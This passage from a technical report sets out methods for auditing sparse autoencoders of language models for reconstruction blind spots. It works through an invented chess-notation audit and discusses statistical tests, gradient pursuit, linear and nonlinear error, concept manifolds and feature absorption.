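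ErrorMap and GRACE describe failures after they happen, so their names don't have to predict where failures will occur. "Computation Error", for example, applies only to wrong answers. A name for an SAE blind spot also has to apply to tokens with low error, because the question is how often tokens of that kind have high error.

### Testing whether a name predicts high error

Detection scoring, when adapted to clusters, should test whether a cluster's name predicts which tokens in new text have errors above the cut-off. Testing whether a judge can use the name to identify members of the cluster is not enough, because a name can pass that test without revealing anything about the SAE. For example, a judge could recognize function words in new text almost perfectly, although the SAE in the invented audit handles them slightly better than the average token.

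The researcher fixes the name and the cut-off, then collects documents not used for the clustering or naming. A judge, either a person or a language model, marks every token that fits the name, without seeing any scores. The researcher then counts how many of the marked tokens exceed the cut-off.

Suppose the audit continues with 100,000 new tokens, of which 1,000 exceed the cut-off, a base rate of 1%. The judge marks 250 of the new tokens as chess notation, and 45 of those (18%) exceed the cut-off, which is 18 times the base rate. The rate for chess notation was 20% in the first part of the audit. Some decline is normal because the researcher chose the chess cluster for its high rate, which may have been partly luck.

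The same test shows when a name is too broad. Suppose chess articles supply 2,500 of the new tokens, including the 250 moves, and the other 2,250 have high error at the base rate. "Text about chess" then covers about 67 high-error tokens, 45 from the moves and 22 from the rest, which is a rate of only 2.7%.

Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of positive and negative cases that a judge gets right, would be a poor score here. The chess name covers only 45 of the 1,000 high-error tokens, or 4.5%, because most of the others have nothing to do with chess. It correctly excludes 99.8% of the remaining 99,000 tokens, so its balanced accuracy is 52%, barely better than guessing, even though the name identifies a real weakness. Balanced accuracy suits an explanation that should account for everything a latent does, but an SAE can have many separate weaknesses, and one name need not cover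 them all.

The judge's mistakes usually lower the measured rate. If 50 of the 250 marked tokens were not chess notation and had the ordinary 1% rate, the true rate for chess would be 44.5/200, or about 22%. Missed tokens distort the rate more if the judge tends to miss the same odd notation that the SAE reconstructs badly. Checking a sample of the judge's decisions by hand, including some unmarked tokens from chess articles, would reveal this.

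To keep the cost down, a language model can first pick out the passages that contain chess notation and then mark tokens only in those, rather than judging every token. Cutting 100,000 tokens into passages of 32 gives 3,125 passages. At the prices Paulo and colleagues give for detection with Llama 3.1 70B, the first pass would cost about 20 cents per name. Testing names that depend on distant context would require longer passages and cost more.

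### How certain the 18% is

If the 250 tokens were independent, the usual 95% interval would be

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}} = 0.18 \pm 0.048$$

or about 13% to 23%. However, chess moves come in long lists, and tokens in one list share the same players, notation and surrounding text. If the SAE fails on one move, it is more likely to fail on the next. Ten moves from one game therefore provide less evidence than ten moves from ten games.

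A standard correction replaces $n$ with an effective sample size. If each document supplies $m$ tokens and the correlation between outcomes in the same document is $\rho$, then

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.2, the same 45 out of 250 give very different intervals depending on the number of documents:

| Documents | Tokens per document | Effective sample size | 95% interval |
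|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1 | 250 | 13% to 23% |
| 50 | 5 | 139 | 12% to 24% |
| 10 | 25 | 43 | 7% to 29% |

All three intervals lie far above the 1% base rate. Tokens of similar position, frequency and activation length are a stricter comparison, and their rate was 4% in the first part of the audit. The lower end of the last interval is not far above 4%, and the formula is unreliable with only ten documents. Resampling whole documents gives an interval without a guess at $\rho$, but it is also unreliable with so few documents. If a researcher can judge only 250 tokens, it is better to take a few from each of many documents.

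### Edited pairs

Even a name that predicts high error may describe the wrong property. Chess moves are short strings of letters and digits, and the SAE may have trouble with all such strings. To check, the researcher can write pairs of sentences that differ only in the named property. "White now plays e4" and "Please check cell e4" end with the same string, but only the first is about chess. If the error is high only in the chess sentence, the result supports the name. If it is high in both, a better name might be "a letter followed by a digit".

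Another kind of pair keeps the same chess moves but changes the notation, for example from "Nf3" to the older English form "N-KB3". If the error falls, the problem lies in the modern notation rather than in chess moves generally. This comparison is looser because the tokens differ.

The sentences should sit inside longer passages, since errors tend to be unusually small in the first few tokens of a text. Both versions should also have the same number of tokens before the tested token. Suppose the researcher writes 40 pairs and the error is higher in the chess version of 30. If each version were equally likely to have the higher error, the chess version would have it in 30 or more pairs about once in 900 tries. The size of the difference also matters, because the error could be consistently higher in chess sentences and still fall below the cut-off.

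EleutherAI's post proposes a similar check for latents, replacing the active tokens with synonyms that should not activate the latent, but it reports no test of the idea. In a cruder experiment to find latents that respond to a token whatever its context, EleutherAI put the token among 19 random ones and checked whether the latent was still active. Many latents in the early layers of GPT-2 were. Random context is less suitable for an audit, because random text may itself be hard to reconstruct. Awkwardly edited sentences carry the same risk, so it is best to start some pairs from real chess text and others from real text on another subject.

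A language model can write the pairs, but testing on those pairs can't replace the test on real text. When EleutherAI asked a model to write ten examples for each of 300 explanations, a significant fraction of the explanations yielded no examples that activated the latent. A model asked for chess moves might likewise write only famous openings, which the SAE may reconstruct better than other moves.

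### Testing many names

An audit with 200 names and a 5% significance level would produce about ten false positives if no name predicted high error. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so each name needs a p-value below 0.05/200, or 0.00025. This makes even one false positive unlikely, but it also misses many real categories.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false positives among the names that pass. The researcher sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $i$ for which

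$$p_{(i)} \leq \frac{i}{m} \times 0.05$$

and accepts every name up to that rank. Suppose the four smallest of 200 p-values are 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0007 and 0.02. The limits for those ranks are 0.00025, 0.0005, 0.00075 and 0.001. If none of the larger p-values meets its limit either, three names pass, whereas only one passes under Bonferroni.

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether deleting latents for single words lowers the model's score for those words more than deleting comparable latents does. They ran 208 tests, one for each layer of seven combinations of model and SAE. The effect remained significant in 178 layers after Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

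Significance tests should account for the fact that tokens from the same document aren't independent, since otherwise the p-values will be far too small. The tests should also compare each group with similar tokens, not the whole corpus. The count of tests must include every name the researcher tried, so five candidate names for each of 200 clusters make 1,000 tests. If the researcher rewrites a name after seeing the results, the new version must be tested on fresh text.

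### Another SAE of the same model

Repeating the test on another SAE of the same model shows whether the failure is specific to the first. The researcher keeps the same 250 marked tokens, sets a new cut-off at the top 1% of the second SAE's errors, and counts how many tokens exceed it. If about 40 do, chess notation is probably hard for SAEs of this model in general. If only three do, the blind spot is in the first SAE, and the second may be the better tool for studying chess.

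SAEs of different sizes often have high errors on the same tokens, so a second SAE with the same training recipe is a weak test. An SAE from another family, meaning a set trained with a different recipe, is a stronger one. Cho and colleagues compared families by deleting latents that respond to a single word, not by measuring reconstruction error. They checked whether the word kept roughly its former rank among the tokens favored at the same layer. If it did, other latents had probably compensated.

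On Gemma-2-2B, this happened for 71% of the latents from Gemma Scope and 68% of those from a BatchTopK family, which fixes the average number of active latents across a batch of tokens. The two families differed more on Gemma-3-1B, with 91% for Gemma Scope and 68% for BatchTopK.

Agreement also depended on the kind of token. Cho and colleagues report that "domain-specific tokens" converged at 93% and function words at 29%. They don't define convergence here, but they probably mean how often a token's latents behaved alike in different families. If reconstruction errors follow the same pattern, a technical category such as chess notation is more likely to reappear in another family than a category of function words. That is a big assumption, because Cho and colleagues studied words that have their own latent, and a blind spot may exist because the dictionary lacks one.

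## Finding out why the dictionary fails on a named category

If chess moves in new text have high error more often than comparable tokens do, the chess category passes its test, but the cause of the error is still unknown. The dictionary may lack a direction for something the model represents about chess. It may have the direction, but the autoencoder may use too few latents per token to include it, or the encoder may fail to select it. The activations may also contain structure that a short sum of directions can't reproduce. In the table and below, "matched tokens" are tokens from other text with similar positions, frequencies and activation lengths.

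| Cause | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| A feature never learned | Find a direction that the category's error vectors share and try to rebuild it from the dictionary | The direction exists, and no small set of dictionary directions reproduces it |
| Too few latents per token | Keep the dictionary and allow more latents | A few extra latents bring the error down to the level of matched tokens |
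| An encoder that fails to select latents | Keep the dictionary and the number of latents, and search for better coefficients | The error falls much more in the category than on matched tokens |
| Structure that a sparse sum doesn't capture | Train new latents on the category | The error on new text stays high even with many new latents |

In their October 2026 survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues divide the obstacles to recovering a feature in much the same way, into training coverage, allocation of latents, inference and geometry. They argue for testing the suspected obstacle while keeping the other conditions matched, because the proposed remedies change different things. For example, sampling more chess text changes the training data, while a better search changes only the coefficients. A researcher who tries another SAE usually changes the width, the L0 and the training data at once, so if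 the error falls, they can't tell which change was responsible.

### Replacing the encoder

An encoder computes all its coefficients in one step, so each detector responds to the activation without taking account of which other latents are active. This can fail even when the dictionary is complete. An example from Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, has three directions in a plane, 120° apart:

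$$d_1 = (0,\ 1), \quad d_2 = (0.87,\ -0.5), \quad d_3 = (-0.87,\ -0.5)$$

For the activation (0.17, 0.30), detectors that use the same three directions output 0.3, 0 and −0.3. After ReLU only the first latent is active, and the reconstruction is (0, 0.30), which misses a quarter of the activation's squared length. Since 0.4 times $d_1$ plus 0.2 times $d_2$ gives the activation, the dictionary has the directions it needs, but the encoder computes the wrong coefficients for them.

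The test is therefore to keep the dictionary and search for better coefficients for each token. Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind did this with an existing algorithm, gradient pursuit, in a research note published with Conmy and Nanda's *Activation Steering with SAEs*. The algorithm starts with an empty reconstruction and adds the dictionary direction that best matches what is still missing. It then adjusts the coefficients of all the chosen directions and repeats until it has used the allowed number of directions.

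On a one-layer model, the search recovered clearly more of the loss than the original encoders did at the same L0. It did very badly with a random dictionary of the same size, so a good search can't make up for poor directions. The search is therefore a reasonable way to judge a dictionary separately from its encoder.

Engels and colleagues ran gradient pursuit on SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, giving each token as many latents as the encoder had used. Total FVU fell by only 3 to 5%, so the encoder seems to cause little of the error on the average token at this layer. But gradient pursuit is greedy and can miss the best combination of latents, so the encoder's true share may be larger.

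A category that makes up 0.2% of the text also barely affects an average, so the researcher should run the search separately on the chess tokens and on matched tokens. If the mean squared error falls from 12 to 7 on the chess tokens but only from 6 to 5.8 on the matched tokens, the encoder is the main problem for chess. If both errors fall by about 4%, the main cause is something else.

The search can improve the reconstruction without finding the features the model uses. In the example from Cui and colleagues, the activation was built from three features with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Equal amounts of the three directions cancel out, so the search returns 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The test can show that the dictionary can reconstruct chess tokens, but the coefficients it finds may not match what the model represents.

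### Allowing more latents

The same search can test whether the SAE uses too few latents per token. The researcher keeps the dictionary fixed, raises the number of latents allowed, and measures how fast the error falls.

The line of source code discussed earlier needs 80 directions, but $k$ is 64. If the dictionary contains all of them, 16 more latents remove the remaining error. If a direction is missing, extra latents help only if they happen to point partly along it. In a dictionary of 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the one closest to the missing direction would have a cosine similarity of about 0.083 with it, so adding it would remove 0.083², or about 0.7%, of the missing part. Sixteen extra latents would remove about 10%, and removing half would take about 100.

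Real dictionaries aren't random, so related directions may help more than this, but the difference in speed should remain. Extra latents reduce error on all text, so the comparison with matched tokens matters here too.

An SAE trained at a higher L0 has a different dictionary as well as more active latents, so if its error is lower, either difference could be the cause. Comparing the original SAE with it therefore can't replace the search. In Lewis Smith's experiments, the dictionary from an SAE with an L0 of 99 gave the best results even when the search used far fewer latents. Training at a higher L0 can also make the dictionary worse. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features, in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them with 20 active latents and only 23.4% with 50.

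### Looking for a missing direction

If neither a better search nor extra latents help much, the dictionary may lack a direction. The error vectors of the chess tokens should then all contain that direction, and averaging them will reveal it. In the earlier example, each chess error has a shared part of length 1 and a varying part of length 2. Averaged over 400 independent tokens, the varying part shrinks to about 2/√400, or 0.1, so the mean points almost exactly along the shared direction. Moves from the same game are not independent, so the real average would be noisier. Subtracting the mean error of matched tokens also helps, because it removes anything that all errors have in common.

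The next step is to rebuild this direction from the dictionary with gradient pursuit. If one existing direction has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with it, the dictionary already has the feature but the encoder fails to use it. If even ten directions together leave most of it unexplained, the dictionary probably lacks the feature. This test works best when the dictionary lacks only one feature for the category. If the SAE fails on chess because it lacks 50 narrow features, each active on a few tokens, their average may not resemble any of them.

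A concept may also lack a latent because it is rare in the training text. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. Chemical elements mentioned frequently in the training text almost always had a latent, while rarely mentioned ones did not.

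The researchers measured how a concept's frequency affects whether it gets its own latent, using 100 to 200 concepts each from elements, cities, animals and foods. Larger SAEs had latents for rarer concepts. In each SAE, a concept had an even chance of getting its own latent at a frequency slightly below 1 divided by the number of latents that ever activate. The largest SAE had about 12 million such latents, so the even chance came at slightly less than one mention per 12 million tokens. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion such latents to have an even chance. The SAEs' training text closely resembled the model's own, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the concept's frequency in the SAE's training text or in the model's is what matters.

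In the invented audit, chess notation makes up one token in 500. If the SAE's training text is similar, even a small dictionary should have a latent for chess moves in general. A missing direction is more likely to represent something narrower, such as a pinned piece or a particular opening. That would fit with the SAE handling 1,600 of the 2,000 chess tokens well.

A dictionary can represent a category without a dedicated latent for it. Templeton and colleagues note that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. A researcher who finds no latent for an opening should check whether several broader latents reconstruct its direction before concluding that the dictionary misses it.

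### Linear and nonlinear error

To separate the linear part of the error vector from the nonlinear remainder, Engels and colleagues fit a linear map, given by a matrix $B$, that minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Bx - e(x)\|^2$$

and define

$$e_{\text{lin}}(x) = Bx, \qquad e_{\text{non}}(x) = e(x) - Bx$$

(The fit also includes an offset, left out here.) Adding the linear part back to the reconstruction gives the nonlinear FVU, the share of variance that neither the SAE nor the linear map explains:

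$$\text{FVU}_{\text{non}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - (\hat{x} + Bx)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

If an SAE has an FVU of 0.24 and the linear map predicts half of the error's variance, the nonlinear FVU is 0.12.

A linear map from the activations can predict an SAE's errors if the SAE is missing whole directions. If a missing feature doesn't overlap with others, the map can reproduce the error exactly by copying the activation along that feature's direction. Across SAEs of different sizes for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error vectors. It explained less for wider SAEs and for those with a higher L0. Its predictions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activations, so it was not just correcting a general shrinkage of the reconstructions.

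In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the nonlinear FVU stayed roughly constant as SAEs with the same L0 grew wider, while the linear part of the error shrank. Engels and colleagues infer that the features a larger SAE would learn are mainly in the linear part. In other layers the nonlinear part also fell a little with width, though there were few SAEs to compare.

#### What the two parts contain

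Engels and colleagues model the error as a sum of three things:

$$e(x) = \sum_{i\ \text{missing}} w_i\,y_i \;+\; \text{Dense}(x) \;+\; \sum_{i\ \text{learned}} \big(w_i\,y_i - \hat{w}_i\,\hat{y}_i\big)$$

The first sum contains features the SAE never learned, each with direction $y_i$ and strength $w_i$. The middle term is anything in the activation that isn't a sparse sum of directions. The last sum contains the SAE's mistakes on features it did learn, where $\hat{w}_i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ are its versions of the strength and direction. The paper suggests the linear part consists mostly of the first two terms and the nonlinear part mostly of the third.

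They tested the idea on artificial activations made from an SAE's own reconstructions, with latents removed to imitate missing features and noise added to imitate the other two terms. Their estimates of the two kinds of noise correlated at 0.98 and 0.90 with the amounts they had added. But the method failed when they built the activations from random directions. Even without noise, the linear map missed some of the removed features.

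They also trained new SAEs on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error separately. The original SAE, at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, had about 16,000 latents and an L0 near 60, and was chosen because the two parts of its error were about equally large. After training on about 100 million tokens, the SAE for the linear part had an FVU of about 0.54 and the SAE for the nonlinear part about 0.59. In detection scoring of 1,000 random latents from each, latents from the linear part's SAE scored about five percentage points higher.

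Both differences are in the expected direction but small. The second SAE still explained about 41% of the variance of the nonlinear part, so this part has plenty of sparse structure. Some of that structure may come from the first SAE's mistakes, because an error in the strength of a learned feature lies along that feature's direction, which the second SAE can learn again.

The nonlinear part also affects the model's predictions. Each part raises the loss roughly in proportion to its size, the linear part perhaps slightly more, so a researcher cannot dismiss either as noise.

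The gradient pursuit result fits Engels and colleagues' explanation less well. If the nonlinear part of the error came mainly from wrong coefficients, a better search should have reduced it, but it hardly changed. They suggest that the search mostly corrects easy linear errors such as shrinkage. The remaining mistakes could lie in the learned directions, which the search doesn't change, or the greedy search may repeat many of the encoder's mistakes.

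#### Using the split on one category

A researcher could compute both parts for the chess tokens and expect a missing chess feature to appear in the linear part. For a rare category, this can fail badly. Suppose the missing feature has a strength of 5 on the 0.2% of tokens that are chess moves and 0 elsewhere. Its variance over the whole text is about 0.002 × 25 = 0.05. If other features add a variance of 0.45 along the same direction, and the linear map can't separate them out, it recovers only

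$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.45} = 10\%$$

of the feature's strength. On a chess token, an average of 4.5 of the 5 units then count as nonlinear error, or 81% of the squared length. The split would suggest that the SAE had made mistakes on features it knew, although it had never learned this one.

Fitting the map on a sample where half the tokens are chess moves raises the feature's variance to 6.25 and the recovered share to 93%. The researcher should test such a map on documents it wasn't fitted on. Even then, a large linear part could come from either a missing feature or dense structure, because both can be linear functions of the activation.

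### Curved and dense structure

Some concepts don't correspond to a single direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (April 2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues filled template sentences with different days, colours, temperatures and ages, then plotted the activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. The activations lay along smooth curves and surfaces, which they call manifolds, and nearby points had similar meanings. Moving an activation along such a curve, for instance from Wednesday to Thursday, smoothly changed the model's predictions.

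An SAE can reproduce a curve in two ways. A small, fixed group of latents can span the flat space that contains the whole curve, or separate latents can each cover a short stretch of it. The researchers trained SAEs of five designs on 500 million tokens and found a mixture of the two, which they call dilution. For example, some of the latents for years were active on years with the same last digit, while others represented the decade. Explaining the curves as well as possible took many more latents than the number of dimensions the curves occupy.

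Bhalla and colleagues analysed only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. They found that SAEs break curved concepts into many pieces, which makes single latents harder to interpret, but they did not show that curved concepts have unusually high error.

A circle shows when curvature would raise the error. If the SAE uses one latent at a time and has $n$ directions spaced evenly around the circle, the largest error for a point at distance 1 from the centre is

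$$\|e\|^2 = \sin^2(\pi/n)$$

With one latent at a time, eight directions leave up to 15% of the squared length unreconstructed, and 32 directions leave up to 1%. With two latents at a time, three directions 120° apart are enough to reconstruct every point exactly. Curvature alone therefore doesn't prevent an SAE from reconstructing the points, but it uses up latents, and the resulting error can look like the result of too few latents per token.

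To test whether the dictionary is covering a curve too coarsely, a researcher can write sentences that differ only in one quantity, such as the year or the square on a chessboard, and average the error vectors for each value. If the averages trace a smooth curve as the quantity changes, coarse coverage is probably the problem. If the dictionary were missing a single feature, the averages would all lie near one line.

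Dense structure is harder to identify because its error spreads over many directions with no short description. The researcher can count the principal components needed to explain most of the variance in the category's error vectors. If it takes five, a few new latents may be enough. If it takes hundreds, the error could be dense, or it could come from hundreds of separate missing features. Training new latents is the best way to tell these two cases apart, since an SAE should be able to learn sparse features given enough text.

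### Training on rare concepts

Since Templeton and colleagues' work, researchers have tried to reach rare concepts without very large dictionaries. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) took an existing SAE and trained it further on text about one subject. For physics, they used 9,200 tokens from physics papers to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of similar text from a web corpus. The SAE had 16,384 latents and was trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2B.

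The control was the same SAE trained further on the whole web corpus. At the same L0, the physics version raised the loss on new physics papers less than the control did when spliced in. Text retrieved by similarity of meaning worked better than text retrieved by matching words, especially on physics questions written in a different style. Repeated training on the original 9,200 tokens helped on physics papers but hurt on the questions, probably because the SAE was learning the format of the papers.

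The researchers also listed the ten tokens that each latent most strongly promotes in the model's output. More of the rare physics tokens appeared on the physics version's lists than on the control's. This is indirect evidence of new concepts, since a latent can promote a word without representing the corresponding concept.

They also tried a loss that gives more weight to badly reconstructed tokens. For $N$ tokens with losses $L_i$ and a tilt $t$, it is

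$$\tilde{L} = \frac{1}{t}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t L_i}\right)$$

If nine tokens have a loss of 1 and a tenth has a loss of 5, the ordinary average is 1.4 and the tenth token has 10% of the influence on training. With $t = 1$, the tilted loss is 2.85 and the tenth token has 86% of the influence. On a tiny model trained on children's stories, an SAE trained with an extreme tilt had lower error on rare tokens but slightly higher average error. On physics text, the tilt made latents easier to describe, while training on specialised text without the tilt did not. The tilt would also give extra influence to garbled tokens if the training text contains many.

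Another experiment simulates missing latents. Muhamed and colleagues took a classifier that distinguished professors from nurses in short biographies but relied on gender, and deleted latents to remove that reliance. Accuracy on the group it classified least accurately was 76.0% with ordinary SAEs for Pythia-70M and 88.5% with SAEs trained further on similar biographies. Retraining the classifier afterwards reduced the gap to half a point, 89.0% against 89.5%.

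Accuracy was 48.6% when the SAEs were first cut to an eighth of their latents, and further training on the retrieved text raised it to 78.8%. That suggests a small SAE can recover what it needs for one subject. But the paper doesn't report the cut-down SAEs' accuracy after the same amount of training on general text, which might also have recovered some of the loss.

Cui and colleagues instead weight some coordinates of the activation more heavily in the reconstruction loss. In their simplified model of an SAE, which uses the same matrix for the encoder and decoder, training recovers the true features reliably only when very few are active at once. When more features are active, Cui and colleagues recommend giving less weight to coordinates where many features overlap. Nobody can observe this overlap directly, so they treat high variance in a coordinate as a sign of little overlap.

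With this weighting, the scores for descriptions of latents on Pythia-160M rose by an average of 3.8 percentage points across twelve layers, with gains between 0.8 and 6.9. These scores measure interpretability, so the gains don't show that the error on rare concepts falls. The weighting could even increase that error, since a rare feature adds little to the variance of any coordinate.

### The repair test

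The most direct way to check whether a category lacks latents is to add some. The researcher freezes the existing SAE, adds perhaps 100 latents, and trains only these on chess text. A second copy of the SAE gets 100 latents trained on the same amount of ordinary text. Both copies are then ready for testing on new chess tokens and on matched tokens. In an invented example, the mean squared errors might be:

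| Latents added | Chess | Matched tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| 100 trained on chess | 7.2 (−40%) | 5.9 (−2%) |
| 100 trained on ordinary text | 11.4 (−5%) | 5.7 (−5%) |

If $F_C$ is the percentage fall on chess and $F_M$ the fall on matched tokens, the effect specific to chess is

$$(F_C - F_M)_{\text{chess-trained}} - (F_C - F_M)_{\text{control}} = (40 - 2) - (5 - 5) = 38 \text{ points}$$

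If the latents trained on chess had instead reduced the chess error to 10.8 and the matched error to 5.4, both errors would have fallen by 10%. The chess error would have fallen by 1.2 and the matched error by 0.6, but only because the chess error was twice as large to begin with. Larger SAEs usually reconstruct everything somewhat better and tend to reduce each token's error by a similar proportion, so one would expect equal percentage falls from any larger dictionary, whether or not the original had a gap for chess.

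The number of active latents per token must also stay the same. A TopK SAE with $k$ = 64 should still select 64 in total from the old and new latents. If the new latents are added to the original 64, reconstruction of chess tokens may improve simply because more latents can be active. For a JumpReLU SAE, the researcher can raise the thresholds until the L0 on chess tokens matches the original.

Nobody appears to have published the repair test in this form. The physics experiment by Muhamed and colleagues comes closest, because its control received further training on general text. But further training changed all the existing latents instead of adding new ones. The main comparison was also between two SAEs on physics text, so it doesn't show whether the improvement was larger on physics than on comparable text about other subjects.

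Even a fall specific to chess doesn't prove that a direction was missing. Each new latent has its own detector, so it could duplicate an old direction that the encoder was failing to select. It could also combine five old directions that often occur together, which would free four latents for other uses. To tell these cases apart, the researcher can try to rebuild each new direction from the old dictionary with gradient pursuit. A close match with one old direction suggests that the encoder was failing to select it. A good match from a handful of old directions suggests that the SAE was allowed too few latents per token. If the old dictionary can't reproduce the new direction, the SAE had probably never learned the feature.

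If the new latents hardly reduce the error on new chess text, it helps to check the error on the chess text used for training. If that error has fallen a lot, the latents have memorized particular games, and the researcher needs more text. If the error stays high on both, it makes sense to try 1,000 latents before concluding that the structure is dense. A steady fall in error as latents are added could mean that the concept is curved and each new latent covers another short stretch of it, or that the dictionary is missing many narrow features. Averaging the errors for each value of a quantity, as with the years, can help distinguish these explanations.

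## Missing concepts that leave little error

Every step so far begins with high-error tokens. If the dictionary lacks a concept that makes up only a small part of each activation, few of the affected tokens rank high enough to be clustered, which leaves little evidence for naming the concept.

Suppose the squared error averages 10 per token, with a standard deviation of 3 across tokens. The model represents whether a speaker is being sarcastic, but the dictionary has no direction for it. On sarcastic tokens, the missing part has length 0.71 and is at right angles to the rest of the error, so it adds 0.71², or about 0.5, to the squared error, a rise of 5%. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the cut-off for the top 1% of tokens is about 17, and 1.5% of sarcastic tokens exceed it. The table shows the result for a concept with 2,000 tokens in a corpus of a million, along with some larger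 gaps.

| Error added by the missing concept | Share of its tokens above the cut-off | Tokens on the list of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 31 |
| 1.5 | 3.4% | 68 |
| 3 | 9.2% | 185 |
| 6 | 37% | 744 |

About 20 of the 31 sarcastic tokens would have been on the list anyway. A clustering algorithm has little chance of finding such a group.

The effect is easy to measure for someone who already suspects it. The mean errors of 2,000 sarcastic tokens and 2,000 matched tokens would differ by 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.09 if the tokens were independent. The ranking misses this difference because it includes only extreme cases. It therefore makes sense to list important concepts and compare the mean error for each with that of matched tokens, whatever the ranking shows.

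A loss-based score would detect the gap if the text that follows depends on the sarcasm. Suppose removing one unit of the sarcasm direction raises the loss by 2 nats. Losing the missing 0.71 units then raises it by about 1.4 nats, while the rest of the error, though much larger, may hardly affect the prediction. If many tokens carry the same information, the loss rises only when the researcher splices all of them. If the model uses the concept only to answer questions such as "Was she serious?", no loss or KL score will detect the gap unless the test texts include such questions.

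### Low error without the right features

Nobody knows the full list of features in real activations, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues built artificial activations in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time, and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. The most common features were about 20,000 times as frequent as the rarest.

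All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but the TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones. Missing rare features barely changes the average error because they activate so seldom. In the distribution tested, the rarer half of the features accounts for only about 0.7% of all feature activations, so an SAE could miss 1,600 features and lose less than 1% of the variance.

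Scoring single tokens helps only somewhat. On a token where a rare feature is active, missing that feature adds at most about 1 to a squared error that averages about 6. The increase may be smaller, because 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions overlap a lot, so other latents can reconstruct part of the missing feature. Random directions overlap less in a real model with 2,304 dimensions.

Rarity isn't the only cause. When Korznikov and colleagues made all features equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, but the other three designs still recovered almost none while explaining about 67% of the variance.

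They also trained SAEs on language models while keeping every dictionary direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These explained 79% of the variance, against 85% for ordinary SAEs. The constraint is fairly loose, since a cosine of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37°, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature it started at right angles to. The result still shows that a dictionary can reconstruct well with directions some way off the true ones.

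### Feature absorption

A concept's latent can fail to activate on some tokens where the concept is present, without raising the error. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls this feature absorption. Because "short" starts with S, an SAE with one latent for "short" and one for "starts with S" would need to activate both on every occurrence of the word. It can use one fewer active latent by adding the starts-with-S direction to the "short" latent and leaving the general latent inactive.

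Suppose the two features each have strength 1 and lie at right angles. Two separate latents need coefficients that add up to 2. A single latent of unit length, pointing halfway between the two directions, needs a coefficient of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, so training that rewards sparsity favours the single latent.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features. When the features were independent, the SAE learned one latent for each. When one feature appeared only with another, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific latent and still reconstructed its inputs perfectly.

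They then found the same pattern in a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. Latent 6510 is active on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word, is active there instead. Its direction has only about a fifth of 6510's similarity to a linear probe for "starts with S", but it is about five times as active, so it contributes a similar amount of the probe's direction. Deleting latent 1085 affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than deleting any other latent. When the researchers removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 before deleting it, the deletion no longer had a significant effect.

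Absorption appeared in every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, and more often in wider and sparser ones. Their absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number the probe classifies correctly. It probably underestimates absorption because it doesn't count cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then attention has moved the letter information to another token.

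In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) question whether a strict hierarchy of concepts causes absorption. In one TopK SAE for the same model, the latent for S missed 682 tokens that start with S. A latent for the fragment "st" was active on 306 of them, but it was also active on "estanding", which doesn't start with S. Across their SAEs, about half of the tokens covered by absorbing latents didn't start with the letter concerned, so overlapping latents may explain absorption better than a specific concept nested inside a general one.

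The SAE represents "short" well, so the word is not a blind spot by this report's definition. But a researcher who uses latent 6510 to collect every word that starts with S will miss it, and no error ranking will reveal the omission. To find it, the researcher needs labelled examples to train a probe for the concept on the activations, and can then list the tokens that the probe classifies as positive but on which the latent doesn't fire.

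### Concepts spread over a whole passage

In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues argue that ordinary SAEs favour surface features such as particular words and formatting. Training rewards an SAE for reconstructing each token's activation separately, so these details compete with meaning for a limited number of active latents. In September 2026 they compared SAEs with 65,536 latents on Qwen3.5-9B-Base. One kind encoded the activations of single tokens, and another, Mean-Chunk, encoded the average activation over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens.

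In a sample of 1,000 latents from each SAE, 34.8% were high-level for Mean-Chunk and 17.2% for a token-level BatchTopK SAE. A latent counted as high-level if at least six of ten passages on which it was strongly active shared a concept that no simple rule, such as a fixed phrase, could identify.

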